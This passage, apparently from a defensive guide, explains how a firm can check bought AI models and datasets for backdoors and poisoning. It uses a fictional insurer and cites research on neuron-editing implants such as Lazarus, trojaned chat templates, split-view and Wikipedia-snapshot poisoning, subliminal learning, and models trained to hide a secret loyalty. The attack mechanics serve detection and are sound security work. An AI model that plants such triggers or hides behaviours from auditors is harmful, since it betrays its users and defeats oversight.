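A common mistake is to rate a model by its supplier's fame instead. Fame does matter, and the agencies recommend trusted sources as a simple way to reduce the risk. But it affects only one part of the calculation:

> expected loss ≈ (chance of a backdoor) × (chance that its trigger appears) × (damage from the payload)

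Suppose a famous supplier is one-tenth as likely as an unknown one to deliver a backdoored model. If the famous supplier's model can pay out up to £100,000 and the unknown supplier's model only £100, the famous supplier's model still has 100 times the expected loss, assuming the triggers are equally likely to appear. The firm can only guess at the chance of a backdoor, but it sets the payment limit itself. A famous name on a download page may also be false, as the fake Qwen models showed, or may belong to the base model's developer rather than to whoever modified it.

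### What the assessor can see

The other limit on depth is the assessor's access to the model or data.

| Access | Checks it allows | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for repeated phrases and odd labels, trace sources, train a small model on the data and test it | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |
| Weights, plus the declared base model | Compare the two and see what changed | Backdoors already in the base model |
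| Weights alone | Search for triggers, measure internal activity, test compressed or retrained copies | Triggers based on meaning or context |
| API with token probabilities | Choose prompts and see how likely other answers were | Triggers that nobody thinks to try |
| API with text only | Choose prompts, repeat them, compare the answers with another model's | The same triggers, and payloads that appear only occasionally |
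| Logs of the model in use | Look for strange outputs or actions and what came before them | Payloads that look normal, and harm done before anyone reads the logs |

Higher rows don't automatically include lower ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data and documentation as a separate kind of access, which it calls "outside-the-box".

Assessors should write down exactly what they had access to, because the usual labels are unreliable and two assessors who both report "grey-box" access could have seen entirely different things. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for a company that has a model's logs, prompts and tool records but not its weights, which they describe as the most common situation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited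 view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or neuron activity.

More access doesn't guarantee that an assessor finds more. Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny them when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Flattery can surface in many ordinary conversations, so the result may not hold for a behaviour that only a random string triggers. It's still a good reason for an assessor who has the weights to run behavioural tests too.

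If a model has few permissions, the cheap checks in its row of the table may be enough. If it has many permissions and its weights are available, the firm should run the full range of checks. If it has many permissions but is available only through an API, the firm cannot run the deeper checks at any price, so it must either negotiate more access or reduce what the model is allowed to do.

### Ranking Tarn's three purchases

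The coding agent comes first. It can write and run code on a machine that holds passwords and keys, so a payload could reach the customer database or any software Tarn ships. The stranger has disclosed nothing about its training. Tarn also has the weights, so it can run checks that might find something. The planned use of the agent goes against advice from the Australian agency and its partners to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

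The dataset ranks second. The £500 limit applies to each claim, not to the total, so a fraud ring that got 1,000 false claims through before anyone noticed would take up to £500,000. A payload could also send honest customers' claims to "investigate" and delay their payments. Tarn can inspect every row and test the finished model before using it, though a few hundred bad rows would be easy to miss in a million.

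The letter-writing model comes last, although Tarn knows less about how it works than about the other two. An employee reviews each letter before it reaches the customer, and would catch an absurd one but might miss a refund that was £20 too low. With only API access, Tarn can run a small set of tests on the letters where a mistake would matter most, such as cancellations and complaints, and have a second person check a sample of the figures.

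This order depends on the planned uses. If Tarn let the hosted model send letters and issue refunds by itself, that model would move above the dataset. If the engineers used a bought dataset to fine-tune the coding agent, that dataset would need as much scrutiny as the agent. Tarn can also lower the risk before testing starts. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that an attacker who controls a model's output can do less harm. For example, Tarn could move the coding agent to a separate machine with no passwords or internet access, and require a person's approval before the agent can release code. The agent could still write a security hole into the login code, so that scenario would stay at the top of the assessor's list.

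## Checking a model's origin, files and changes from its base

Before running a downloaded model, an assessor can do the easiest checks, which show whether the files are the ones the publisher released, whether any of them can run code, and how the weights differ from those of the declared base model. Tarn should run these checks on its coding agent's checkpoint on an isolated machine, before anyone loads the model on the build server.

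### Hashes, signatures and accounts

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. If Tarn's copy has the same hash as the publisher's original, Tarn has the publisher's file. But Tarn must get the publisher's hash from somewhere an attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and the hash listed there.

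Digital signatures let users check who signed a model and whether its files have changed since. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify the signature and recompute the hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a specification for signing models in 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA began using it that year for models in its catalogue. *Lazare, veni foras* also mentions C2PA, a standard for authenticating photographs and other media that now covers models and their training data.

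A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key signed them, but not that the model was clean at the time. If an employee edits the weights before release, the company will sign the edited version, and a developer who unknowingly starts from a backdoored base will sign the result. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) lists insiders, stolen accounts and access to a build pipeline among the ways an attacker could reach a checkpoint before deployment, and a signature applied afterwards would be valid in every case.

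If there is no signature, the assessor has to rely on the account that published the model. Following a link from the developer's own website is safer than searching the platform by name, because there are many fake copies. A large number of downloads is no reassurance, since one of the two trojan-carrying models that Düzgün found had 1,488 downloads.

The same attack shows why an assessor should approve an exact revision of a model and not just its name. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker changed the chat template on 26 November, so a user who read the template the day before would have found nothing wrong. Tarn should record a hash for every file it approves, including the template and tokeniser, and repeat the checks whenever a file changes.

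Even two copies with the same hash can behave differently. Different processors can give slightly different results for the same long calculation because they round numbers differently along the way. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a backdoor triggered by this difference. The researchers taught a model to request a tool, then trained part of the network to suppress the request. The backdoor stayed dormant on an NVIDIA A100 processor, but the same weights ran a shell command on a Mac. A matching hash shows that Tarn has the right file, but Tarn still needs to test that file on the hardware it will use.

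### Files that can run code

Some model files contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads them. Pickle, a format built into Python, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious pickle file can therefore be enough to install malware. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights.

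If a model comes only as a pickle file, the assessor can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine and delete the original. Conversion removes any code embedded in the file but doesn't change the weights, so any backdoor in them remains.

| Part of the download | What it can do | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Run code on loading | Ask for safetensors, or convert in isolation |
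| Safetensors weights | Hold a learned backdoor | Compare with the base |
| GGUF file | Hold weights, a chat template and hidden extra data | Read the template and account for every byte |
| Custom Python code | Anything the user's account can do | Refuse it, or read it and fix the version |
| Chat template | Add text to every prompt | Compare with the base developer's template |
| Tokeniser | Change how text reaches the model | Compare with the base developer's tokeniser |

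Custom code can undo the benefit of a safe weight format. Some models have a design that standard software doesn't support, so the publisher supplies Python files to build the network. Hugging Face's main library won't run these files unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, and tutorials often tell people to turn it on. Tarn's checkpoint is supposed to be a fine-tuned copy of an existing model. If the base runs without custom code, the copy should too, and the stranger would have to explain any custom code that came with it.

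GGUF, the usual format for running models on a personal computer, holds the weights and the chat template in one file. Reading the template takes a few minutes, and there is seldom a good reason for one to contain a web address, a shell command or a test for particular words in the user's message. This check would have caught the three models that responded to "What is".

File scanners automate part of this work by looking for known malware and calls to dangerous functions. They are quick and worth running on every file, but attackers can evade them. Pickle instructions run in order, for example, so a deliberately damaged file can run malicious code before the loader reaches the damage and stops. Attackers have used such files against scanners that couldn't read them to the end. In one of the GGUF models, the attacker compressed the trojan so that it wouldn't match known file signatures.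 It's hard to tell how often scanners miss malicious files, because a count of flagged files doesn't include the ones they missed.

An assessor can find data attached to a GGUF file without recognising what it is. The header gives the size of every block of weights, so the assessor can calculate where the last block should end. If it should end at byte 8,000,000,000 and the file is 8,003,000,000 bytes long, the model doesn't use the last 3 megabytes. The trojans were in this part of the file, which the software that runs the model never reads. Düzgün offers GGUF Radar, a tool that inspects GGUF files and rebuilds clean copies of them.

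### A backdoor in seven neurons

A model can pass all these checks and still have altered weights. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that their method, Lazarus, can plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had discovered the main idea on its own in February.

A neuron of the kind they changed has three lists of weights, which we can call g, u and d. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the text so far. The neuron then adds this to the model's internal state:

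> silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

The function silu returns a value near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for strongly positive ones. So g acts as a gate that determines when the neuron is active, and d determines which tokens become more likely when it is.

Lazarus rewrites a few neurons that have almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. When the trigger is present, these neurons become active and each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. A command that short can still do serious damage, because it can download and run a much longer script.

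Using 23 example sessions, the researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last such layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work, so that a trigger would make it produce a harmless command that prints a marker. In tests on recorded sessions, the edited model produced the command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. When the model wrote freely, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time, though in one set-up the command also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger.

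The attack worked less well on another model, Qwen3.6-27B. It succeeded 51% of the time with 23 sessions and a trigger in the agent's working context, and 83.7% of the time with 2,393 sessions.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. The unedited Qwen model completed 46.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, and the two edited versions each completed 42.0%. That gap of four tasks out of 88, each attempted once, is within the sampling error of about five percentage points on either score.

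The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which an edited Nemotron model had to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then a connection error from the server triggered it to output a command that downloaded and ran a remote script with full control of the test container. Microsoft says it hasn't seen any attacker use the technique.

### Looking for the edit without the original

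The researchers then tested whether AI agents could find the edits. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but they didn't have the original for comparison or any hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | 114 edited checkpoints | 103 unedited checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
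| GPT-6 Astra | 83 flagged, 0 called clean, 31 undecided | 1 flagged, 0 called clean, 102 undecided |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 flagged, 47 called clean, 3 undecided | 2 flagged, 96 called clean, 5 undecided |

The two agents raised only three false alarms between them, so an alarm from either was good evidence of tampering. Opus's "clean" verdicts were much less reliable, since it gave them to 41% of the edited checkpoints. Astra never called a checkpoint clean.

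The researchers also built a simpler detector from five measurements of the weights, including whether a neuron's weights are unusually large and whether its output points unusually directly at one token. These signs are hard to avoid in this attack because an edited neuron has to override what the model would otherwise have written. The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

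The edited checkpoints used to build the detector and those used to test it came from the same attack on the same three models. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that the detector's performance on other kinds of edit is unknown. The paper also proves a minimum size for an edited neuron's weights, but this minimum falls when the attacker spreads the command over more neurons.

The original weights would help an auditor distinguish tampering from features the model already had. In an early trial, the researchers asked an agent to audit an unedited Nemotron model, and the agent reported an attention sink as tampering. An attention sink is a position in the text that attracts a great deal of the model's attention, and it is normal in language models. Without the original weights, the agent had no way to see that the sink had been there from the start.

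### Subtracting the base

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can spot the edits. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who calls this good news but adds that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. All the detection rates above come from tests without the original weights, so they don't measure how much the comparison improves detection. It should still work, because subtracting the original weights from the model's weights removes anything odd that was already in the base.

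The assessor first downloads the declared base from its developer and checks its hash or signature. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, matching hashes settle the question. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, the assessor measures how much each neuron changed. Let wₙ be the weights of neuron n in the base and w′ₙ its weights in the checkpoint. The relative change is

> cₙ = ‖w′ₙ − wₙ‖ / ‖wₙ‖

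where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. A value of 0.02 means that the neuron changed by 2% of its original size. The assessor can then calculate what share of the total change is in the ten neurons that changed most:

> S = (sum of cₙ² for the top ten) / (sum of cₙ² for all neurons in the layer)

Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many neurons, whereas an implant like Lazarus makes large changes to a few. The invented figures below show what Tarn might find in a layer with 12,000 neurons.

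| What happened to the base (invented figures) | Change in a typical neuron | Change in the top ten | Top ten's share, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.05 each | 0.5% |
| Implant, no fine-tuning | 0 | 3 in seven neurons, 0 in the rest | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, then an implant | 0.02 | 3 in seven neurons, 0.05 in the rest | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 0.02 | 0.05 each | 0.5% |

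For ordinary fine-tuning, the ten largest changes contribute 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, and the other 11,990 neurons contribute 11,990 × 0.02² ≈ 4.8, so S is about 0.5%. In the third row, the seven implanted neurons contribute 7 × 3² = 63, far more than all the other neurons combined, so fine-tuning the model first doesn't hide the implant.

Real models won't give such tidy results, so Tarn shouldn't use these figures as thresholds. It would be better to compare the checkpoint's S with the values for several fine-tuned versions of the same base from developers Tarn has reason to trust. If those values are all below 2% and the stranger's checkpoint is at 60%, someone should look closely at the ten neurons. A high value isn't proof of an attack, because some developers make small, deliberate edits to correct a model's factual errors.

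Tarn should repeat the calculation for every layer, since an attacker doesn't have to use the last one. The small edits that Dabholkar and colleagues' agents made should also stand out against an unmodified original. Measuring the total change in each layer helps detect edits spread over many neurons. In 2023 Mithril Security altered the open model GPT-J-6B to repeat one falsehood, using a technique that makes a single, simple change to a whole block of weights. The edited model did as well as before on standard benchmarks. An assessor who compared it with the original would have found differences only in the edited part.

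Compression complicates the comparison because rounding changes nearly every weight. Tarn can avoid this by comparing the full-precision checkpoint with its base, then making the 4-bit copy itself. It would then not have to trust whoever uploaded the compressed version, but it would still have to test its own 4-bit copy because compression activates some attacks.

Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. This is sensible when the base is available, because the comparison requires no training and no guesses about the trigger.

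### When the comparison fails

Many models can't be compared with their base because the uploader doesn't name one. An uploader can also name the wrong base. The assessor should notice this easily if the two models were trained separately, because nearly all the weights will differ greatly, but will then have to find the real base or skip the comparison.

If the base model already contains a backdoor, subtracting the base from the fine-tuned model removes the evidence, because the difference shows only what the later fine-tuning did. This is a realistic problem, since the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in base models survived later fine-tuning. Tarn can compare the base with its own base, if it has one, but will eventually reach a model that somebody trained from scratch, which has no base to compare it with.

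The last row of the table shows the most important failure. When an attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data, the model learns the backdoor and its legitimate task at the same time, and the changes for both can be spread over thousands of neurons, so the top ten's share may look normal. Tarn has particular reason to worry because its checkpoint is a coding agent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. If Tarn finds a share of 0.5%, it can be fairly confident that nobody made a crude implant after the fine-tuning, but it has learned very little about what the stranger put in the training data.

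An attacker can also hide behind changes that users want. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, points out that all of them differ from their originals, so it's hard to tell whether someone also added a backdoor. All five malicious models that Düzgün found were advertised as uncensored, and one had "abliterated" in its name.

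Harabor and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by shifting the models' internal activity in a chosen direction as they ran. A direction based on general questions about the model's behaviour worked no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for this method.

When the weight changes are too broad to interpret, the assessor can compare what the two models do internally with the same input. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, a speaker named Kumar recommends subtracting their activations, the numbers that each layer produces while processing text:

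> ΔA(x) = A(fine-tuned, x) − A(base, x)

Kumar then trains a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to describe these differences as combinations of a limited number of features. If fine-tuning has taught the model to respond consistently to a trigger, one of the features may correspond to that response. The assessor doesn't have to know the trigger in advance, but the inputs must include it or something close enough to produce the same response. If they don't, the assessor needs trigger recovery, which reconstructs the trigger from the model itself.

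### Adapters

An adapter is already a set of changes to a base model, so the assessor doesn't have to work them out by subtraction. In LoRA, the most common type, the base's weight matrix W stays the same and the adapter supplies two narrow matrices, B and A. The model then uses

> W′ = W + BA

There is usually a scaling factor as well. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter can change the whole matrix with 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

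The test for a few heavily changed neurons is of limited use here. The product BA can alter every row of W, and each row's change is a mixture of the same 16 patterns. A backdoored adapter may therefore look much like a clean one when the assessor measures the changes neuron by neuron.

Detectors for adapters examine the patterns instead. *Lazare, veni foras* cites two. PEFTGuard (2025) is a classifier trained to recognise backdoored adapters, so an attack unlike those in its training data has a better chance of getting past it. Z-PEFT (2026) needs no such training and analyses the adapter's spectrum, meaning how strongly the adapter uses each of its patterns. The security company CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

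A clean adapter can be loaded onto a backdoored base model, so the assessor has to check both. They should also test the exact combination that will run, including any compression or other adapters.

One practical advantage of adapters is that the user can switch them off. Tarn could run the same coding tasks on the base with and without an adapter, using settings that make the outputs repeatable, and have someone review every difference. If an adapter meant to improve code formatting also changes how the model writes password checks, Tarn should find out why before using it. This comparison would miss a backdoor if none of the tasks contained its trigger.

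## Examining a dataset for poisoned examples

An assessor who has a dataset can read every example in it, which is seldom possible with the training data behind a downloaded model. Among Tarn's million old claims, a few hundred planted rows could be enough to affect a model trained on them, and they might look like all the others. The assessor should therefore find out where the rows came from before trying to spot bad ones.

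### Where the data came from

Some of the largest public datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who uses one has to download the content again. If a domain on the list has expired, an attacker can buy it and put something else at the same address. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because the curator saw one version of the content and the user trains on another. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that the attack was practical. NSA gives the costs in *AI Data Security*, guidance it published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In many cases, about $1,000 would buy control of enough content to poison such a dataset effectively. For COYO-700M, a large collection of captioned images, $60 could be enough.

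Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month, at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot, which keeps the change even if other editors soon undo it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

| Kind of data | How an attacker gets in | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses | Buys an expired domain | A hash for every item, checked at download |
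| Snapshot of a site anyone can edit | Edits pages just before the snapshot | A snapshot that a trusted party has verified |
| Pages from a general web crawl | Posts a page | Items that appear on many separate sites |
| Bought or commissioned rows | Works for the supplier or a contractor | The contributor's identity for every row, and signed revisions |

The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a broker who has never checked the data for poisoning can sign it honestly. Tarn would learn more by asking which insurers the claims came from, who made or labelled each decision, and whether the broker can mark every row with its contributor.

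The agencies' suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples is doubtful. Souly and colleagues found that dilution made little difference, and more recent work shows that it can make things worse.

### Repeated strings and contradictory answers

A model will learn a fixed-string trigger only if the string appears in many of the poisoned rows. The assessor can therefore count words and short phrases, compare the counts with those in a trusted dataset of the same kind, and read the rows that contain anything unexpectedly common. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter of this type on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger is the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter flagged every poisoned row and no clean ones, but it also flagged 3.6% of rows in a separate, entirely clean dataset.

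Near-duplicates are also worth finding, since an attacker may write hundreds of rows from a few templates. NSA and its partners recommend removing duplicates because they distort training. The assessor should read them before removing them, because 200 almost identical claims that all name the same garage are evidence of poisoning.

Counting words won't find a trigger that occurs naturally in the data, as garage names do in insurance claims, but the assessor can check the decisions attached to each name. In an invented example, 70% of Tarn's rows are marked "pay" and one garage appears in 300 rows. A freelancer planted 250 of those, all marked "pay". If 35 of the 50 genuine rows are also marked "pay", the garage's rate is 285 out of 300, or 95%. The standard error for 300 rows is about 2.6 percentage points, which puts the garage more than nine standard errors above the average. Among several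 thousand garages, a few will be two or three standard errors from the average by chance, but chance won't produce a gap of nine.

There could still be an innocent explanation, such as a garage that only replaces windscreens. The calculation also only works if somebody thinks to group the rows by garage. If the trigger were a phrase in the customer's description, there would be no column to group by.

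A more general version of this check compares near-identical inputs. Software turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the claims closest to it and flags those with a different decision. This suits poisoning in which the planted answer is wrong. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built datasets with this kind of poisoning in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. In one, the trigger was any text about AI, and the planted rows labelled such text as negative when it wasn't.

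Honest labellers also contradict one another, so many flagged rows will reflect ordinary disagreement. The check misses attacks that add a trigger to examples but keep the correct labels. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on images.

Tarn shouldn't take better test results as a sign that the data is clean. Wu and colleagues designed their datasets to raise benchmark scores, so that developers would want to use them. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%, with 2% to 10% of the source examples poisoned.

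### Looking for outliers

Many automated filters rely on poisoned text being unusual. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. A string of nonsense should have high perplexity, but a trigger in natural language may not. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION, a filter that deletes surprising words from a model's inputs. On one dataset, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 85% to 6%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the attack still succeeded at least 92% of the time on all four of the paper's datasets.

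Poisoned examples could look more normal than clean ones. If the planted answer is short and always the same, a model may predict it easily, so a filter that removes the least predictable examples would keep the poison. An assessor who knew this could inspect the most predictable examples instead, but an assessor who didn't know the attack couldn't tell whether to inspect the most or the least predictable ones.

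Simple filters have also performed poorly in other tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried several anomaly detectors and a language model as judge. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that lightweight anomaly detection was also unreliable for a related problem, poisoned web text that an agent retrieves.

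Another approach is to look for outliers inside a model. Two methods from 2018, both developed when most backdoor research concerned image classifiers, are still the usual points of comparison. Each starts by running the examples through a model and recording its activations. Activation clustering sorts the examples with a given label into groups and treats an odd group as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, then scores example i by

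> sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

where hᵢ is the example's activations and h̄ is the average. If the trigger causes most of the variation, the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

Clustering works less well when one group is very small. If most of the data is poisoned, the clean examples may look like the outliers. Clustering can also find separate groups in data that hasn't been poisoned. Zhao and colleagues ran two newer clustering methods on four clean question-answering datasets. One method removed 48% of the examples in one dataset, and the other removed 43% in another.

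Their own method, GradSentry, scores each example separately. It calculates how training on that example would change the model's output layer, then measures how widely the change is spread over different directions. Let σ₁ to σ₁₆ be the strengths of the 16 strongest directions, and let pⱼ be σⱼ divided by their sum. The score is

> H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to have a higher H than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model having to learn the ordinary task and the link between trigger and payload at the same time.

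GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, including those with the biblical style. It also caught every example that Zhao and colleagues designed specifically to lower the score. On clean data, it kept 97% of examples on average. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or about 6 to 14 hours for a million.

Tarn shouldn't expect the same results, though. Every attack in the test had the same payload, an invitation to click a malicious link, which is out of place in an answer to a factual question, whereas "pay" is a normal answer to an insurance claim. The lowest poison rate in the test was 1%, while 250 rows in a million is 0.025%. GradSentry normally sets its cut-off at the dip between two humps in the distribution of scores, and 250 rows would be too few to make a visible second hump. It would then use a fixed cut-off of 0.7, even though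 the best value varied from model to model. At the average false-alarm rate, it would discard about 28,000 clean rows. Tarn might accept that loss if it could be confident that the poisoned rows would be discarded too.

### How many rows to read

Reading a random sample is the simplest check of all, and the arithmetic is the same as for test prompts. If f is the share of rows that are poisoned, the chance that a sample of n rows contains at least one is

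> P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiment, 250 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a model. If a dataset of a million rows contains 250 poisoned ones (0.025%), a random sample of 1,000 rows has about a 22% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of about 12,000 rows, which would take 100 hours to read at 30 seconds a row.

The reader also has to recognise the poisoned row. A claim that names a garage and ends in "pay" would not look suspicious on its own. If the reader notices only one in ten of the poisoned rows they read, the sample has to be ten times larger, or 120,000 rows.

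Planted rows are easier to recognize when the reader knows who contributed each row. Suppose 200 people each supplied 5,000 rows and one of them planted all 250 poisoned rows. Reading 60 rows from each person still means reading 12,000 rows, and gives about the same 95% chance of seeing a planted one as a random sample of that size. But the roughly three planted rows the reader can expect to see will be together in one person's 60 rows instead of scattered among 12,000, so a repeated garage is much easier to notice.

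### Having a language model read them all

A language model can read the whole dataset, so poisoned examples won't be missed through sampling, but the model may still fail to recognize them. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using data that teaches a model a hidden loyalty to one politician. When a user has extreme views that would help the politician, the trained model encourages the user to act on them, for example through violence or sabotage. Auditors who questioned the finished models mostly missed the loyalty, so it matters whether someone could have caught it in the data.

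They mixed the poisoned examples into ordinary conversations at three rates and drew 100 random transcripts from each mix. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated how concerning each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of data poisoned | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

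Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. These figures are rough because there were so few alarms, and the true precision behind the 33% could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 79%. Lamerton and Roger point out that even one correct alarm is enough to start an investigation, which is fair when there are only three transcripts to read.

Precision doesn't measure how many poisoned transcripts the monitor missed, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate. A random sample of 100 transcripts from the first mix would contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, so the five that got the top rating were perhaps 40% of them. The monitor also raised two false alarms in each mix, about 2% of the clean transcripts.

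At Tarn's scale, those rates would be much less useful. If 250 rows in a million were poisoned, the monitor would catch about 100 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be correct. Precision also fell in the experiment as the poison became rarer. Encouragement to commit violence is also far easier to recognise than a wrongly approved claim. Tarn would do better to ask the model a specific question based on its threat scenario, such as whether the decision follows from the facts of the claim, and to look for a name or phrase that the flagged rows share.

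### Poison that looks harmless on every row

Some data can teach a model a trait without showing any sign of that trait. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. It occurred only when both models had started from the same weights, so the risk to anyone buying data looked narrow.

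Draganov and colleagues removed that limitation. Their poisoned datasets consist of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. Models from several families learned to favour a chosen target after training on them. A filter based on word counts caught at most 5.4% of the poisoned rows, and a language model caught at most 5.8%, even when told the target and how the attack worked. The filters flag clean data at similar rates, so they barely distinguished poisoned rows from clean ones.

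The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the data left after each defence and asked it 50 questions about its favourite things. The table shows the share of answers that named the target. That share was close to zero after training on clean data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of rows at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
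| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewrite every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did not clearly do better than removing rows at random, since a difference of ten points on 50 questions could easily be chance. The method used a general-purpose model's representations of the text because the buyer of a dataset may not have access to the activations of the model to be trained. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the effect for three of the four targets but didn't eliminate it.

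Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the share of rows that were poisoned, not the number. In a version with a trigger, half of the 50,000 rows were poisoned. A freelancer who contributes a few hundred rows in a million therefore probably couldn't carry out this attack, but a supplier who uses a language model to write the whole dataset could. Buyers of synthetic data should ask which model wrote it and what instructions the model was given.

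Rows that are harmless individually can also teach a model something when combined. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete American bird names. The model began to behave like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. A reviewer checking the rows one by one would have seen only bird names.

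Attackers may be able to use an AI model to write poisoned data that looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a safety monitor but still taught a small model harmful behaviour.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Training a small model on only the suspect rows to see what it learns can give a false negative, as Clarke and colleagues show. They took 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model under instructions to answer in German, each in reply to a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the trained model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and still used English with everyone else.

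Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. The experiment with old bird names gave a similar result. With 600 poisoned rows that also contained the name Michael, the persona appeared in 8% of replies to Michael, and adding 20,000 rows with modern bird names raised this to 72%.

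Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned rows, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. It mostly associates German with the task, and the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean rows contain the same task without German, which leaves Michael as the only explanation. In their model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

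> L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

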